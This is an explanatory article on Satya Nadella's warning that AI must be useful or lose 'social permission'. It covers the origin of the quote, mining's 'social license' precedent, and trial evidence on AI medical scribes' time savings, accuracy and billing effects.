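# Satya Nadella's warning that AI must be useful or lose social permission

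## What Nadella said at Davos and how it came to be quoted in October

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned that the public will stop tolerating the electricity that artificial intelligence consumes unless AI visibly improves health, education, public services and business. He calls that tolerance "social permission". He gave the warning on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland, during a half-hour conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock. Microsoft has a large financial stake in whether the public continues to accept AI. It sells a family of AI assistants called Copilot, rents computing power to other firms, and expects about $170 billion of capital spending in calendar 2026, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

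Many readers came across the remark nine months after Nadella made it, when the technology site TechRadar ran it as a "quote of the day" on 25 October 2026. *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) gave it as "We have to do something useful with AI, or we'll quickly lose social permission". The headline did not indicate that the words dated from January.

The quoted words also differ slightly from Nadella's. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026) has a longer passage. Nadella said that "we, as even a global community" had to get to the point of using AI for "something useful that changes the outcomes of people and communities", as well as of countries and industries. "Otherwise, I don't think this makes much sense," he said. He warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission to actually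 take something like energy", a scarce resource, and turn it into tokens (the units of text that an AI model produces) if the tokens were not improving health outcomes, education outcomes, public sector efficiency and private sector competitiveness.

TechRadar's October headline appears to join the first of those sentences to the last. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) had already joined them in its January headline, but with quotation marks around only "do something useful" and "social permission". The October headline put the journalist's connecting words inside the quotation marks as well. It keeps the gist but omits electricity, which is what the permission is for, and the four kinds of result by which Nadella proposed to judge AI. The rest of the headline describes him as challenging "AI pioneers" to do better, whereas he had spoken of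 a global community and asked a good deal of governments, employers and workers.

There is no sign that Nadella repeated the warning in October. The phrase "social permission" is absent from his prepared remarks on Microsoft's earnings call of 28 October, where he named Microsoft's aims as AI that empowers people, organizations' control over their own learning, and trust. The latest essay that month on his blog, sn scratchpad, was *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, which opens with a security problem. Open Magazine's *Microsoft's AI strategy* (2026), from 22 October, describes him as focused on cheaper AI and on helping customers get measurable results from their spending. These are only a few documents, so he may have repeated it elsewhere, and he was still using the phrase months after Davos. *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reported that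 he told AI companies in June 2026 to earn "social permission". But the quotation dates from January, which matters because his prediction includes the word "quickly" and most of a year has now passed in which to check it.

### Tokens, data centers and diffusion

Nadella's warning rests on the fact that generating text with AI takes electricity. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and Copilot, processes text in tokens, each often only part of a word. It generates its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation. Suppliers commonly charge by the token. The calculations run on chips in data centers, which are buildings full of computers, and those built for AI can use as much electricity as a city. New power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Energy is scarce in Nadella's sense because, in the meantime, large data centers compete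 with homes and factories for what the grid can supply.

Nadella measures the supply of AI in "tokens per dollar per watt". Because a watt is a rate of energy use, this is best read as tokens per second for each watt drawn, or equivalently tokens per joule, per dollar spent. The ratio rises when chips become more efficient, electricity gets cheaper or data centers cost less to build. Nadella told Fink that economic growth in any country would be "directly correlated" with this ratio, since tokens are a new commodity and an economy does better when they are cheaper. He also said that token prices halve about every three months.

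Total electricity use is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy each one takes, so producing more tokens per watt does not necessarily reduce it. On the October earnings call, Nadella said one of Microsoft's own coming chips would deliver 40 percent more tokens per watt than leading rivals. Each token would then need about 29 percent less energy (1/1.4 ≈ 0.71), but using 40 percent more tokens would cancel the saving. Microsoft added 24 data centers on five continents that same quarter. If public permission depends on total electricity use, which is also what neighbors of a new data center notice, efficiency alone won't secure it.

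"Diffusion is everything," Nadella said at Davos. Diffusion means the spread of a technology from the firms that make it into ordinary use across companies, public bodies and countries, and most of the talk is about how this might happen.

### The argument of the talk

Nadella began by saying that computing has spent 70 years turning people, places and things into digital records and then using those records to analyze and predict. He placed AI in that line with the web and the mobile phone, and said it might turn out bigger than either. His evidence came from programming, where AI tools had gone from finishing a line of code to answering questions, then to doing small jobs, then to working on whole projects around the clock. Fink added that calculations which used to take BlackRock 12 hours now took minutes. Nadella said that if tokens could raise productivity like that "one firm at a time,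 one country at a time", there would be surplus everywhere.

Fink remarked that surplus could be scary and asked whether it meant fewer workers. He then asked how AI would spread, and Nadella answered the second question. Nadella said people were still admiring AI as a technology in the abstract when they ought to be using it to change something. The passage about social permission comes immediately after this.

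Two of Nadella's four tests, health and education outcomes, concern what happens to patients and students. The other two, public sector efficiency and private sector competitiveness, concern organizations, and the public benefits from an organization's gain only if it leads to a shorter queue, a lower price or a better product. Competitiveness is also an awkward test because it is relative, so a firm can become more competitive simply by taking customers from a rival. Nadella set no threshold or deadline, and his wording leaves it unclear whether AI has to pass all four tests or only one or two.

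He then divided the problem into supply and demand. On the supply side, he said, every country needs "token factories", meaning data centers, spread around the world as electricity is and forming "a ubiquitous grid of energy and tokens". Private companies can pay for the factories, but in most countries governments drive the building of the grid, and a country without a serious plan to modernize its grid will hold AI back. He allowed that companies can generate some of their own power on site, but he did not think that would work at scale in the long run. So the public grants or withholds permission for AI, and in many countries it also has to improve the grid before the benefits can arrive.

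On the demand side, Nadella said, "every firm has to start by using it". He recalled Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind and said AI was the same kind of tool, but ten or a hundred times stronger. His example of a result that benefits everyone was a doctor freed from typing up notes. He thought diffusion depends above all on how many people have the skills to use AI. When he was growing up in the global South, learning Excel or Word could get a person a job. He said the mobile phone had mostly spread consumption, and he wanted learning a tool to help people earn a living again.

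Fink was not entirely convinced. He had just read a research report that found AI use so far was heavily skewed toward educated people and educated economies. Nadella replied that phones and networks already reach almost everywhere, so the models do too. He described a demonstration from early 2023 in which a farmer in rural India asked a chatbot about farm subsidies in a local language and had it fill in a form. The example shows that this is possible, but not how many farmers have done it or whether they received the money. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026), a Financial Times report of the talk, noted that figures from tech companies, including Microsoft, showed the productivity benefits concentrated in richer countries.

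Nadella asked why so many firms were seeing so little gain from AI, and answered that "you have to do the hard work". He said that when personal computers reached offices, companies that had run on faxes and internal memos had to learn to use spreadsheets sent by email, and the gain came from changing how they worked. He gave his own preparation for Davos as a small example. Field staff used to draft notes for his meetings, which headquarters then refined. Now he asks Copilot for a briefing and shares it with colleagues in every department.

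That is a reasonable account of how new tools become useful, and economists have given similar accounts of electric motors and computers. It also makes the claim hard to test, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on the customer's management. On the day of the talk, *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) discussed the claim alongside a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56 percent of companies reported getting nothing out of AI and only 10 to 12 percent reported a benefit in revenue or costs. Those numbers fit Nadella's explanation, but they would also fit if the products were not yet much good, and one survey can't separate the two. If firms that do reorganize their work around AI still see no benefit after some years, Nadella's explanation will have failed.

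Midway through the conversation, Fink had also brought up the talk of an AI bubble. Nadella said the "telltale sign" of a bubble would be that "all we're talking about are the tech firms", because growth would then consist of spending on supply, with no gain on the demand side. A healthy sign, he said, would be a successful new drug that reached the market because AI had sped up its clinical trial. He was confident of the healthy outcome, and pointed out that about half of Microsoft's investment goes outside the United States and depends on local economies there benefiting from AI.

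In this argument, the bubble and the loss of permission are both caused by benefits that never leave the technology industry, but one can happen without the other. A bank that cuts its costs with AI is a customer with a real gain, which is good news for investors, but people living beside the data center may see no benefit.

### What the warning does and does not claim

Nadella warned that AI will lose social permission unless it produces useful results. His warning implies that usefulness is necessary for permission, but it doesn't imply that usefulness is enough.

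Digital Watch's summary of the session attributes to Nadella a sentence containing the words "only if", which would make the necessary condition explicit. That sentence isn't in the transcript, but the conditional statement he did make commits him only to the same necessary condition.

Nadella claimed that AI must be useful to keep public permission, but he did not claim that being useful is enough. It would be evidence against his claim if the public kept letting AI companies take scarce electricity for years while seeing no improvement in its hospitals, schools, offices or public services. Evidence that usefulness is not enough would come from people who agree that AI helps, and perhaps use it every day, but still reject a data center. Cases where people accept useful AI or reject useless AI are less informative because they fit both claims.

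The testing is complicated because permission depends on what people believe about AI's benefits, and those beliefs may understate or overstate them. A hospital might improve its work with software that patients never hear about. Averages can also hide who benefits and who is harmed. AI could pass all four tests for a country as a whole while one county lives with the noise and the transmission lines. Nadella's sentence refers to a single "we" and a single permission, as if one public weighed all the benefits against all the harms.

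It matters to Microsoft whether useful products are sufficient to win consent or only necessary. If they were sufficient, the company could win consent by building and selling AI, which it already wants to do. Otherwise, it may also have to offer things that Nadella's four tests do not name.

### Earlier versions, June to December 2025

Nadella had been trying out the idea for seven months before Davos. *Satya Nadella* (2025), a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator, was recorded on 17 June 2025 at the firm's AI Startup School in San Francisco. In a clip that Nadella posted on LinkedIn, he says history teaches that "if you're going to use energy, you better have social permission". He adds that an industry can't consume the energy if it creates no surplus "as measured by countries and communities".

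Nadella was more exacting in this first version than at Davos. He said who does the measuring, and he gave a rough timetable by saying that the real question of the next five years was whether enough valuable products would be made. He also set a standard of proof. The benefits must show up "in real stats" and not just on the benchmarks AI companies use to compare their models. His examples were everyday ones, such as getting a mortgage approved without waiting two or three months, or the paperwork for discharging a hospital patient.

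The annual letter to shareholders, dated 15 October 2025, is broader and softer than the Davos remarks. In it, Nadella wrote that Microsoft must "earn our permission to operate every day" in every country and community. That sentence concerns everything one company does and doesn't mention electricity. The letter also says that AI is making small businesses more productive, multinationals more competitive and governments more efficient, and is "improving healthcare and education outcomes". One example is a judge in Colombia who was using Copilot to help with a backlog of cases. Nadella told investors that these benefits were already happening. At Davos three months later, he presented nearly the same list as conditions that AI had yet to meet, or might fail to meet. He could sincerely hold both positions, since a few good cases are compatible with doubt about AI's overall effect. But Microsoft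 chose the examples in the letter, and judging whether AI has met the Davos conditions would require something closer to national health statistics.

Around the start of December, Nadella returned to electricity in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, who heads the publisher Axel Springer. The industry "needs to earn the social permission to consume energy", he said, "because we're doing good in the world". CleanTechnica (2025), which quoted the interview, linked the remark to social license, the mining industry's older term for a community's acceptance of a project, and was scornful about an industry that promised to save humanity by burning more fossil fuel. This version of Nadella's warning comes closest to treating good works as sufficient, because it makes "doing good" the reason people consent.

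Nadella published *Looking Ahead to 2026* on the blog sn scratchpad on 29 December 2025. It has the plainest statement of the necessary condition: "For AI to have societal permission it must have real world eval impact." ("Eval" is short for evaluation, so the phrase presumably means an effect that someone can measure outside the laboratory.) He added that choices about where to spend "scarce energy, compute, and talent resources" would matter, and that society would have to agree on them. He conceded that AI's abilities were ahead of anyone's skill in using them.

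Hardly anyone argued about that part, but readers noticed another line, in which Nadella wrote that "we need to get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication". Slop is the popular word for shoddy AI-generated material. In context, he was asking how people should deal with one another once everybody has a machine that amplifies their thinking, which he described as a question of product design. Many took the line as a request to stop complaining. GamesRadar's *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI* mocked it as the plea of a man losing the argument. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI "slop"* (2026) complained that Microsoft had forced Copilot into products where it was often useless, compared Nadella's enthusiasm with his earlier talk about the "metaverse", and predicted that people would keep using the word. Soon afterward,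 "Microslop" was trending on social media.

The same article did mention the sentence about permission, but described it as an admission that AI didn't yet have that permission, which goes slightly beyond what Nadella wrote.

### The reception in January

The Davos talk therefore reached an audience that had been mocking Nadella for three weeks. The business press was kinder, and the Irish Times and Fortune both led with the bubble and his call for wider use. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point where we…'* (2026) treated the warning as good sense about infrastructure. It argued that people had accepted cloud computing's electricity use because they got something for it, and that they might not be as accepting of AI if it looked like a wasteful luxury. Windows Central (2026) discussed the talk alongside reports that Microsoft and Google use more electricity than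 over 100 countries.

Critics objected that Nadella, who sells AI, was answering doubts about it by telling people to use more of it. PC Gamer summarized the part of the talk about demand as an instruction to employers and job seekers to "just start using AI", and thought too many of the uses on offer amounted to transcribing audio, summarizing text and fetching bits of code. It cited a report by researchers associated with the MIT Media Lab that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from AI. Fortune gave what looks like the same figure as the share of AI pilot projects that were failing, which is a different claim. Neowin's *Nadella warns AI needs to prove itself useful* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had pushed AI into File Explorer, Paint and Notepad, often without clear benefit, and suggested that Nadella follow his own advice before "demanding global adoption from every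 industry".

The jibe about code is now out of date, because by October 2026 AI agents were opening more than a third of all proposed code changes on GitHub, the Microsoft site where programmers share their work. The complaint about circularity is more convincing. AI must be useful to keep its social permission, but to become useful it must spread, which requires data centers, a bigger grid and many paying customers. Microsoft stands to profit from all of that, and the public has to supply the electricity before it finds out whether the exchange was worth it.

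The best reply to this is that people can only learn what a general-purpose tool is good for by using it, as offices did with the spreadsheet. Nadella's interest in that answer doesn't make it wrong, and some of what he said went against that interest. He told a room of investors and executives how to recognize a bubble in his own industry and named results by which outsiders could judge it a failure, neither of which he needed to do if he only wanted customers.

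The reply holds, though, only if adoption is treated as a way to find out whether AI is useful and not as proof that it is. A company that installs an assistant in everybody's word processor can report a large number of users whether or not the assistant has helped any of them. Producing that number is much easier than changing how many patients recover or how many children learn to read. Nadella's tests, as he stated them in June 2025 and again at Davos, are based on outcomes of this second kind.

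## What social permission means: the precedent of mining

Nadella did not explain how a public gives or withdraws social permission. Mining companies have worked on that problem for about 30 years. They call a community's acceptance, which no law grants, a "social license to operate". *On the brink of social resistance*, a study of a mining district in East Luwu, Indonesia, uses the similar phrase "social permission to operate" for what a company needs from local communities in addition to its government permit.

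### How mining came by the phrase

The mining industry usually dates the term "social license" to a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. Thomson (2019), in *The social license to operate*, recounts that Jim Cooney, who directed international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, used it there to argue that a legal license from the government was not enough. Local communities could grant or withhold an unwritten license, and a project without one risked conflict, delay or worse. Cooney was thinking of mines in developing countries, according to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*. He warned that companies with only the government's permit could get stuck in legal challenges and never start building.

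The Australian company BHP had recently faced trouble of this kind at Ok Tedi, a copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea that sent sediment down a long river system. After lengthy litigation, it settled out of court with the landholders in June 1996. That December its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, told a newspaper that a company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent, and that BHP had talked to the worst-affected people without listening carefully enough. By then people from the Ok Tedi region had also spoken against BHP at a public review of a diamond mine it wanted to open in northern Canada, though BHP still got the license for that mine.

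*Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) cites the Ellis interview as part of the evidence that Cooney did not invent the term. A Shell executive had used it in a speech in June 1996. The final report of a 1993–1995 British inquiry into business success referred to a company's "licence to operate" 14 times without defining it. The early use closest to Nadella's came in August 1996, when Don Argus, the managing director of National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on their social license, which consisted of trust, reputation and the perception of "whether they are adding real value to communities". Like Nadella, Argus was talking about an entire industry's standing with the public, but he listed trust as well as usefulness.

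### Why pulp mills did more than the law required

It is not obvious how anyone enforces a social license if nobody issues it. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) examined this question at 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, using about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. All the mills used the same production technology, so they faced similar technical problems in different social settings. The pulp industry is a hard test for social license because competition is intense, profits fluctuate, and customers seldom pay extra for a greener product.

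Even so, the mills released on average only 37 percent of the water pollution their permits allowed. One mill had spent $13 million on odor controls that no law required. "The driver is to pacify the community," the researchers were told there. Complaints had dropped from at least 300 a year to about 50.

Gunningham and colleagues explain this by saying that a company operates under legal, social and economic licenses, each of which affects the others. Neighbors can't fine a mill, but they can complain to the regulator, oppose a permit, sue, or damage the company's reputation with its customers. In British Columbia, after dioxin turned up in shellfish near pulp mills in 1988, Greenpeace campaigned against the industry and the province tightened its rules. A 1991 rule required mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds by the end of 2002. The highest discharge rate among the province's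 mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998. Laws can also give neighbors more power. New Zealand's Resource Management Act let individuals challenge changes to a mill's permit, and one mill drew 169 submissions in 1994–95.

The pressure varied widely from place to place. Two of the American mills were in the same state, under the same laws and agencies. The one with an exemplary record stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. The mill that lagged behind was the main employer in a small company town, and it lagged even though its owner appears to have had more money to spend. People also react more to what they can see or smell than to pollution they can't trace, and those in a town with little other work may regard a stink as "the smell of money". Managers at one Canadian mill ignored complaints about effluent drying on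 a riverbank because they judged that the local group had no leverage.

Competition also sets a limit. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut emissions far below what regulators eventually required. When pulp prices fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its rivals, and Champion sold it in 1999.

People objected to the smell, the dioxin and the secrecy, but hardly any of these disputes were about whether paper is useful. The exception involved a mill that competed with other users for scarce water and had a reputation for wasting it. Its managers feared having to cut back sharply if they could not justify the water they used and show what the mill contributed to the local economy. Nadella makes nearly the same argument about electricity. The case suggests that people start asking what an industry is good for when they want the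 resource it uses.

### From rejection to identification

Thomson and another consultant, Robert Boutilier, divided the social license into four levels. At the lowest, the community withholds or withdraws it. At the second, people accept the project, though they may only tolerate it. At the third they approve of it, and at the top they identify with it and treat its future as their own. A company gains acceptance by being legitimate, that is, by following the community's legal, social and cultural norms. It then needs credibility to win approval, and deep trust to reach the top level. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) developed a tool to measure the social license of mines and of the industry as a whole, and validated it in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States.

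A scale of this kind measures acceptance but not its causes. Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, looked for the causes by surveying people in an Australian mining region over time. They estimated how three factors affected trust in the company and acceptance of the mine: the mine's damage to social infrastructure (the housing and services a town relies on), residents' contact with company staff, and the fairness of the company's procedures. They used path analysis, which separates direct influences on an outcome from indirect ones. They found that damage, the quality of contact and fair procedure all had significant effects on acceptance, and that these effects acted through trust. Surveying over time helps, but it can't fully exclude the possibility that people who already liked the mine remembered its staff more kindly.

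The model measured only harmful impacts, so this result is weak evidence against a theory that rests permission on benefits. *On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020), a master's thesis, repeated the analysis near a mine in southern Portugal and added positive impacts. The original pattern held, and the positive impacts had more influence than the negative ones. One thesis about one mine is thin evidence, but it favors Nadella's view because it suggests that the best-known model left out something important. Trust still mattered in Portugal. If people judge a company partly by whether they trust it, a distrusted company will probably get less credit for the same benefit.

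How the benefits are shared matters too. *Building trust is key to mining's social licence* is a report by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on a survey of more than 5,000 people. It found that Australians considered mining a "necessary" industry and a significant contributor to their standard of living, but that their acceptance of it also depended on trust, fair distribution of the benefits and confidence in regulation. *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, by Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, examined the same conditions in Australia, China and Chile. None of Nadella's four tests covers fair distribution.

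Acceptance can also grow. GISERA's *Perceptions of coal seam gas in Queensland 2014–24* (2025), from a research alliance that includes CSIRO and gas companies, reports on four surveys in a farming region with thousands of gas wells. Residents' attitudes, which they rated on a range from "reject" to "embrace", became more positive over the decade. They may have seen benefits or become used to the wells. Either way, a public that dislikes an industry at first does not always shut it down.

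### Who the term serves

John Owen and Deanna Kemp, who study mining's effects on communities, argued in 2013 that the idea of a social license serves companies more than communities. In their account, the industry adopted it to manage opposition and keep projects viable. A company can then count a lack of trouble as success, even with no shared plan for what the district should gain in the long run. The license is also unwritten, which lets companies announce that they have one.

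Companies are much warier of having to get a community's consent before work begins. Policy Innovations' *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* observed that they rarely equate social license with consent because they fear giving a small group a veto. The commentary called this fear unfounded, citing a World Resources Institute finding that Shell may have avoided as much as $72 million in delay costs by seeking consent for a project in the Philippines.

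The best reply to Owen and Kemp is that the mining industry no longer controls how its own term, "social license," is used. Cooney noted in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* that opponents of mines now assert the need for a social license as an inviolable principle. Environmental groups used the term to oppose Canadian pipelines, and The Canadian Press reported complaints that such an ill-defined term was undermining the legal process.

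Vanclay would keep the term but use it more strictly. Communities grant a social license, so a company can't claim one for itself. Although protest shows that the license is missing, the absence of protest doesn't show that anyone has granted it. Vanclay also thinks nobody should try to measure it, which would rule out most of the survey work. That goes too far for a claim like Nadella's, because he predicted that permission would disappear under certain conditions, and nobody could tell whether he was right without some measure of it.

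### Who could give AI permission

A mine's social license covers one project in one place, while the permission Nadella described covers an entire industry's use of electricity, and no single group can grant it. A data center's neighbors can accept or fight it. Households on the same grid can press regulators over their electricity bills, voters can elect people who will restrict the industry, and customers can decline to buy AI.

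The customers are probably the weakest of these. Gunningham and colleagues found that boycotts worked against chlorine bleaching partly because dioxin was in the diapers and coffee filters people bought. Boycotts are harder to organize when the harm comes only from making the product. A chatbot's electricity use is that sort of harm, because the answer reads the same whichever power plant supplied it. Employers also often choose the office software their staff use. People who want to withdraw permission from AI are therefore more likely to use permits, electricity regulation and elections. *Effective Community Engagement during the Environmental Assessment of a Mining Project* lists the means that communities in northern Canada have used against unwanted projects: protests, blockades, legal challenges and interventions in regulatory reviews. A town that doesn't want a data center can use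 most of these.

But a town has less power over the AI industry than over a mine, because a mining company has to dig where the ore is, while a developer turned away by one county can often build in another. Slowing AI as a whole would take a great many refusals, or a law. The developer still has to win over some community eventually. Bice and Otor (2026), who work on social license for major infrastructure, advise builders to form trusting relationships with local people very early in a project.

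The Australian surveys show that a national public can have an attitude toward an industry. *Social Licence to Operate*, a paper on equestrian sports, likewise treats the public's acceptance as applying to an entire activity. But a national public has no simple way to give permission. It can elect a government, usually on other issues, and the government can pass laws. A legislature may have the power to override a town that refuses a data center. The developer would then have a legal license, but the neighbors would still be opposed.

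Some people would reject the whole discussion because nobody ever asked the public for permission. At Davos, Nadella spoke of losing permission as if the industry already had it. Companies built data centers with whatever permits the law required and added assistants to software that people already used. Under Vanclay's rule, the public's silence during this did not count as permission. Elected officials did approve many of the data centers, which counts for something, but approving a building is a much smaller decision than approving AI.

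The objection to the word "permission" is fair, but it doesn't refute Nadella's prediction. People can stop tolerating something they never agreed to, and the lowest level of acceptance on Thomson and Boutilier's scale requires only toleration. Nadella's earlier remark that the industry "needs to earn" permission is more accurate. The objection is stronger on timing, because AI companies use the electricity before they show the benefits. Under the consent standard that mining companies have resisted, a company would have to give a community the relevant information, and enough time to consider it, before building anything.

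## Health: AI that writes doctors' notes

At Davos, Nadella gave the example of a doctor who can "spend more time with the patient" because AI types up the notes, fills in the medical record and enters "the right billing code", according to Digital Watch's transcript. He said this would serve the insurer, the provider and the patient better.

The software he had in mind is called an AI scribe, after the human assistants who take notes for some doctors. It is a good test of his warning because doctors already use it widely and researchers have studied it in randomized trials, which assign people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance. On Microsoft's October earnings call, Nadella said the company had "automated 30 million patient encounters" between July and September 2026, up 70 percent in a year. That implies about 18 million in the same quarter of 2025. Ten health care providers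 had each used Microsoft's products to document more than a million visits since January. "Automated" is an overstatement, since the doctor still examines the patient and the software only does the paperwork. The figure also measures how much the software is used, not whether health outcomes improve, which was Nadella's own test.

### From the microphone to the bill

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how doctors at Stanford used Microsoft's scribe, then called DAX Copilot, through a phone app. The doctor tells the patient about the recording and presses a button. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. The draft has sections for the history of the illness, the physical examination, the test results, and the doctor's assessment and plan. It appears in the record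 system within minutes. The doctor corrects it and confirms having reviewed it. A doctor, a professional coder or another program then uses the note to choose the billing codes.

Mistakes can enter at every step. Speech recognition can mishear the name or dose of a drug, and the language model can misinterpret even an accurate transcript. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The AI scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The example comes from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes.

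Doctors are supposed to catch such errors when they review the note, but a wrong sentence is hard to spot in a fluent note, especially at the end of a long clinic. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) reported concern that undetected mistakes could lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

Even a sound draft can lead to errors when combined with the hospital's other software. While preparing for their trial, researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that a change to a note template had cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79 percent to 35 percent. Accuracy recovered after they redesigned the template and retrained the users, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). They noticed the drop because they were auditing the codes, which a busy clinic might not do.

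### Time saved and burnout

NEJM AI published two randomized trials of AI scribes in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) describes the first, which assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial lasted two months and covered 14 specialties.

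Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes, relative to the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fits the data) ran from 1.8 to 17.2 percent. Physicians with Microsoft's product spent 1.7 percent less, with an interval from a 9.4 percent saving to a 5.9 percent increase, so Microsoft's scribe may have saved no time, or nearly as much as Nabla did. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which probably reduced the average saving for both.

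The Wisconsin trial tested a third product, Abridge, on 66 doctors and other practitioners over 24 weeks. All of them eventually got the scribe, starting in week 1, 7 or 13 at random. This "stepped-wedge" design lets researchers compare people who have the tool with people still waiting for it, and each person before and after. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes, with an interval from 10 to 33 minutes.

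Work outside working hours also seemed to fall, by half an hour a day. But *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, reports that the estimate drops to 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, and is no longer statistically significant once the most extreme 3 percent of daily figures are excluded.

The results on burnout are better than those on time. In Wisconsin, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.62. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports this as a 20 percent reduction. Practitioners' professional fulfillment hardly changed. At UCLA, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among physicians with Microsoft's scribe, and by 0.23 among those with Nabla,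 though the interval for Nabla just included zero. Lukac and colleagues treated these as secondary findings that larger trials need to confirm.

Oddly, physicians with Microsoft's scribe felt less exhausted without measurably saving time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of a later study, similarly said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the minutes saved are unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. Perhaps typing while listening is tiring, and a scribe relieves that strain even if it saves little time. But burnout scores are self-reported, and everyone in these trials knew whether they had the scribe. The Wisconsin team also enrolled only practitioners willing to use it. People who get a tool they wanted may report feeling better for that reason alone.

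Mishuris's study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues at five American academic institutions. It is much larger than either trial but was not randomized. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports the saving as 13 to 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, with no significant change in after-hours work. In a smaller pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, although most believed they were saving hours a week. Their burnout did not change significantly.

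These results make some earlier figures look too optimistic. epocrates' *AI scribes show promise in easing clinician burnout, documentation burden* (2025) summarizes a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent in 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much burnout would have fallen anyway. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled the available studies and rated the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. The interval around its estimate runs from a large time saving to a moderate time loss.

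Saving 15 minutes a day is still worthwhile, and a hospital could reasonably buy an AI scribe just to make its doctors dread paperwork less. After the trial, the University of Wisconsin's health system extended the software to 556 clinicians. According to Afshar and Baumann, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

### Accuracy

The UCLA physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 2.7 for Microsoft's scribe and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The physicians reported one mild adverse event. The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes, apparently using a language model as the grader. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. They scored lowest, 3.97, on pulling information together, which requires more judgment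 than any other part of a note.

These scores are hard to interpret because there are no matching scores for notes that doctors typed themselves, and tired doctors also leave things out and copy old errors forward. A check of diagnosis codes in Wisconsin offers a fairer comparison. Professional coders reviewed a sample of 6,110 notes, half of them written with the AI scribe. On a ten-point scale of how well the notes agreed with the billed diagnoses, notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 and the others 5.94. This scale doesn't measure whether a note matches what happened during the visit.

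Notes may also be getting longer. Wong (2026) reported both changes in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*. Longer notes give the next doctor more to read, which may offset some of the time saved, and they can also support larger bills.

### Who pays for a fuller note

Nadella's claim that the right billing code helps the insurer, the provider and the patient depends on how American doctors charge. A bill has a diagnosis code for what is wrong with the patient and a visit code for how complicated the visit was, with up to five levels. Insurers pay more for higher levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent, and the note is the evidence for both. If a scribe records three problems where a hurried doctor would have typed one, the same visit may justify a higher level.

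Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco studied 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. The adopters billed 5.8 percent more "relative value units", which Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, uses to price a doctor's work. At Medicare rates, the increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician, and insurers did not reject more of the claims. But the adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week. Becker's Physician Leadership noted in *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* that the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from extra care and how much from more complete billing codes.

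Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding* reports that during an eight-week pilot at University of Toledo Health, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 41 to 45 percent, and the share billed at level 5 rose from 3 to 5 percent. The clinicians had no software suggesting codes, so better notes alone may have raised the bills. However, the pilot was short and had no comparison group, and the company uses the result as a selling point.

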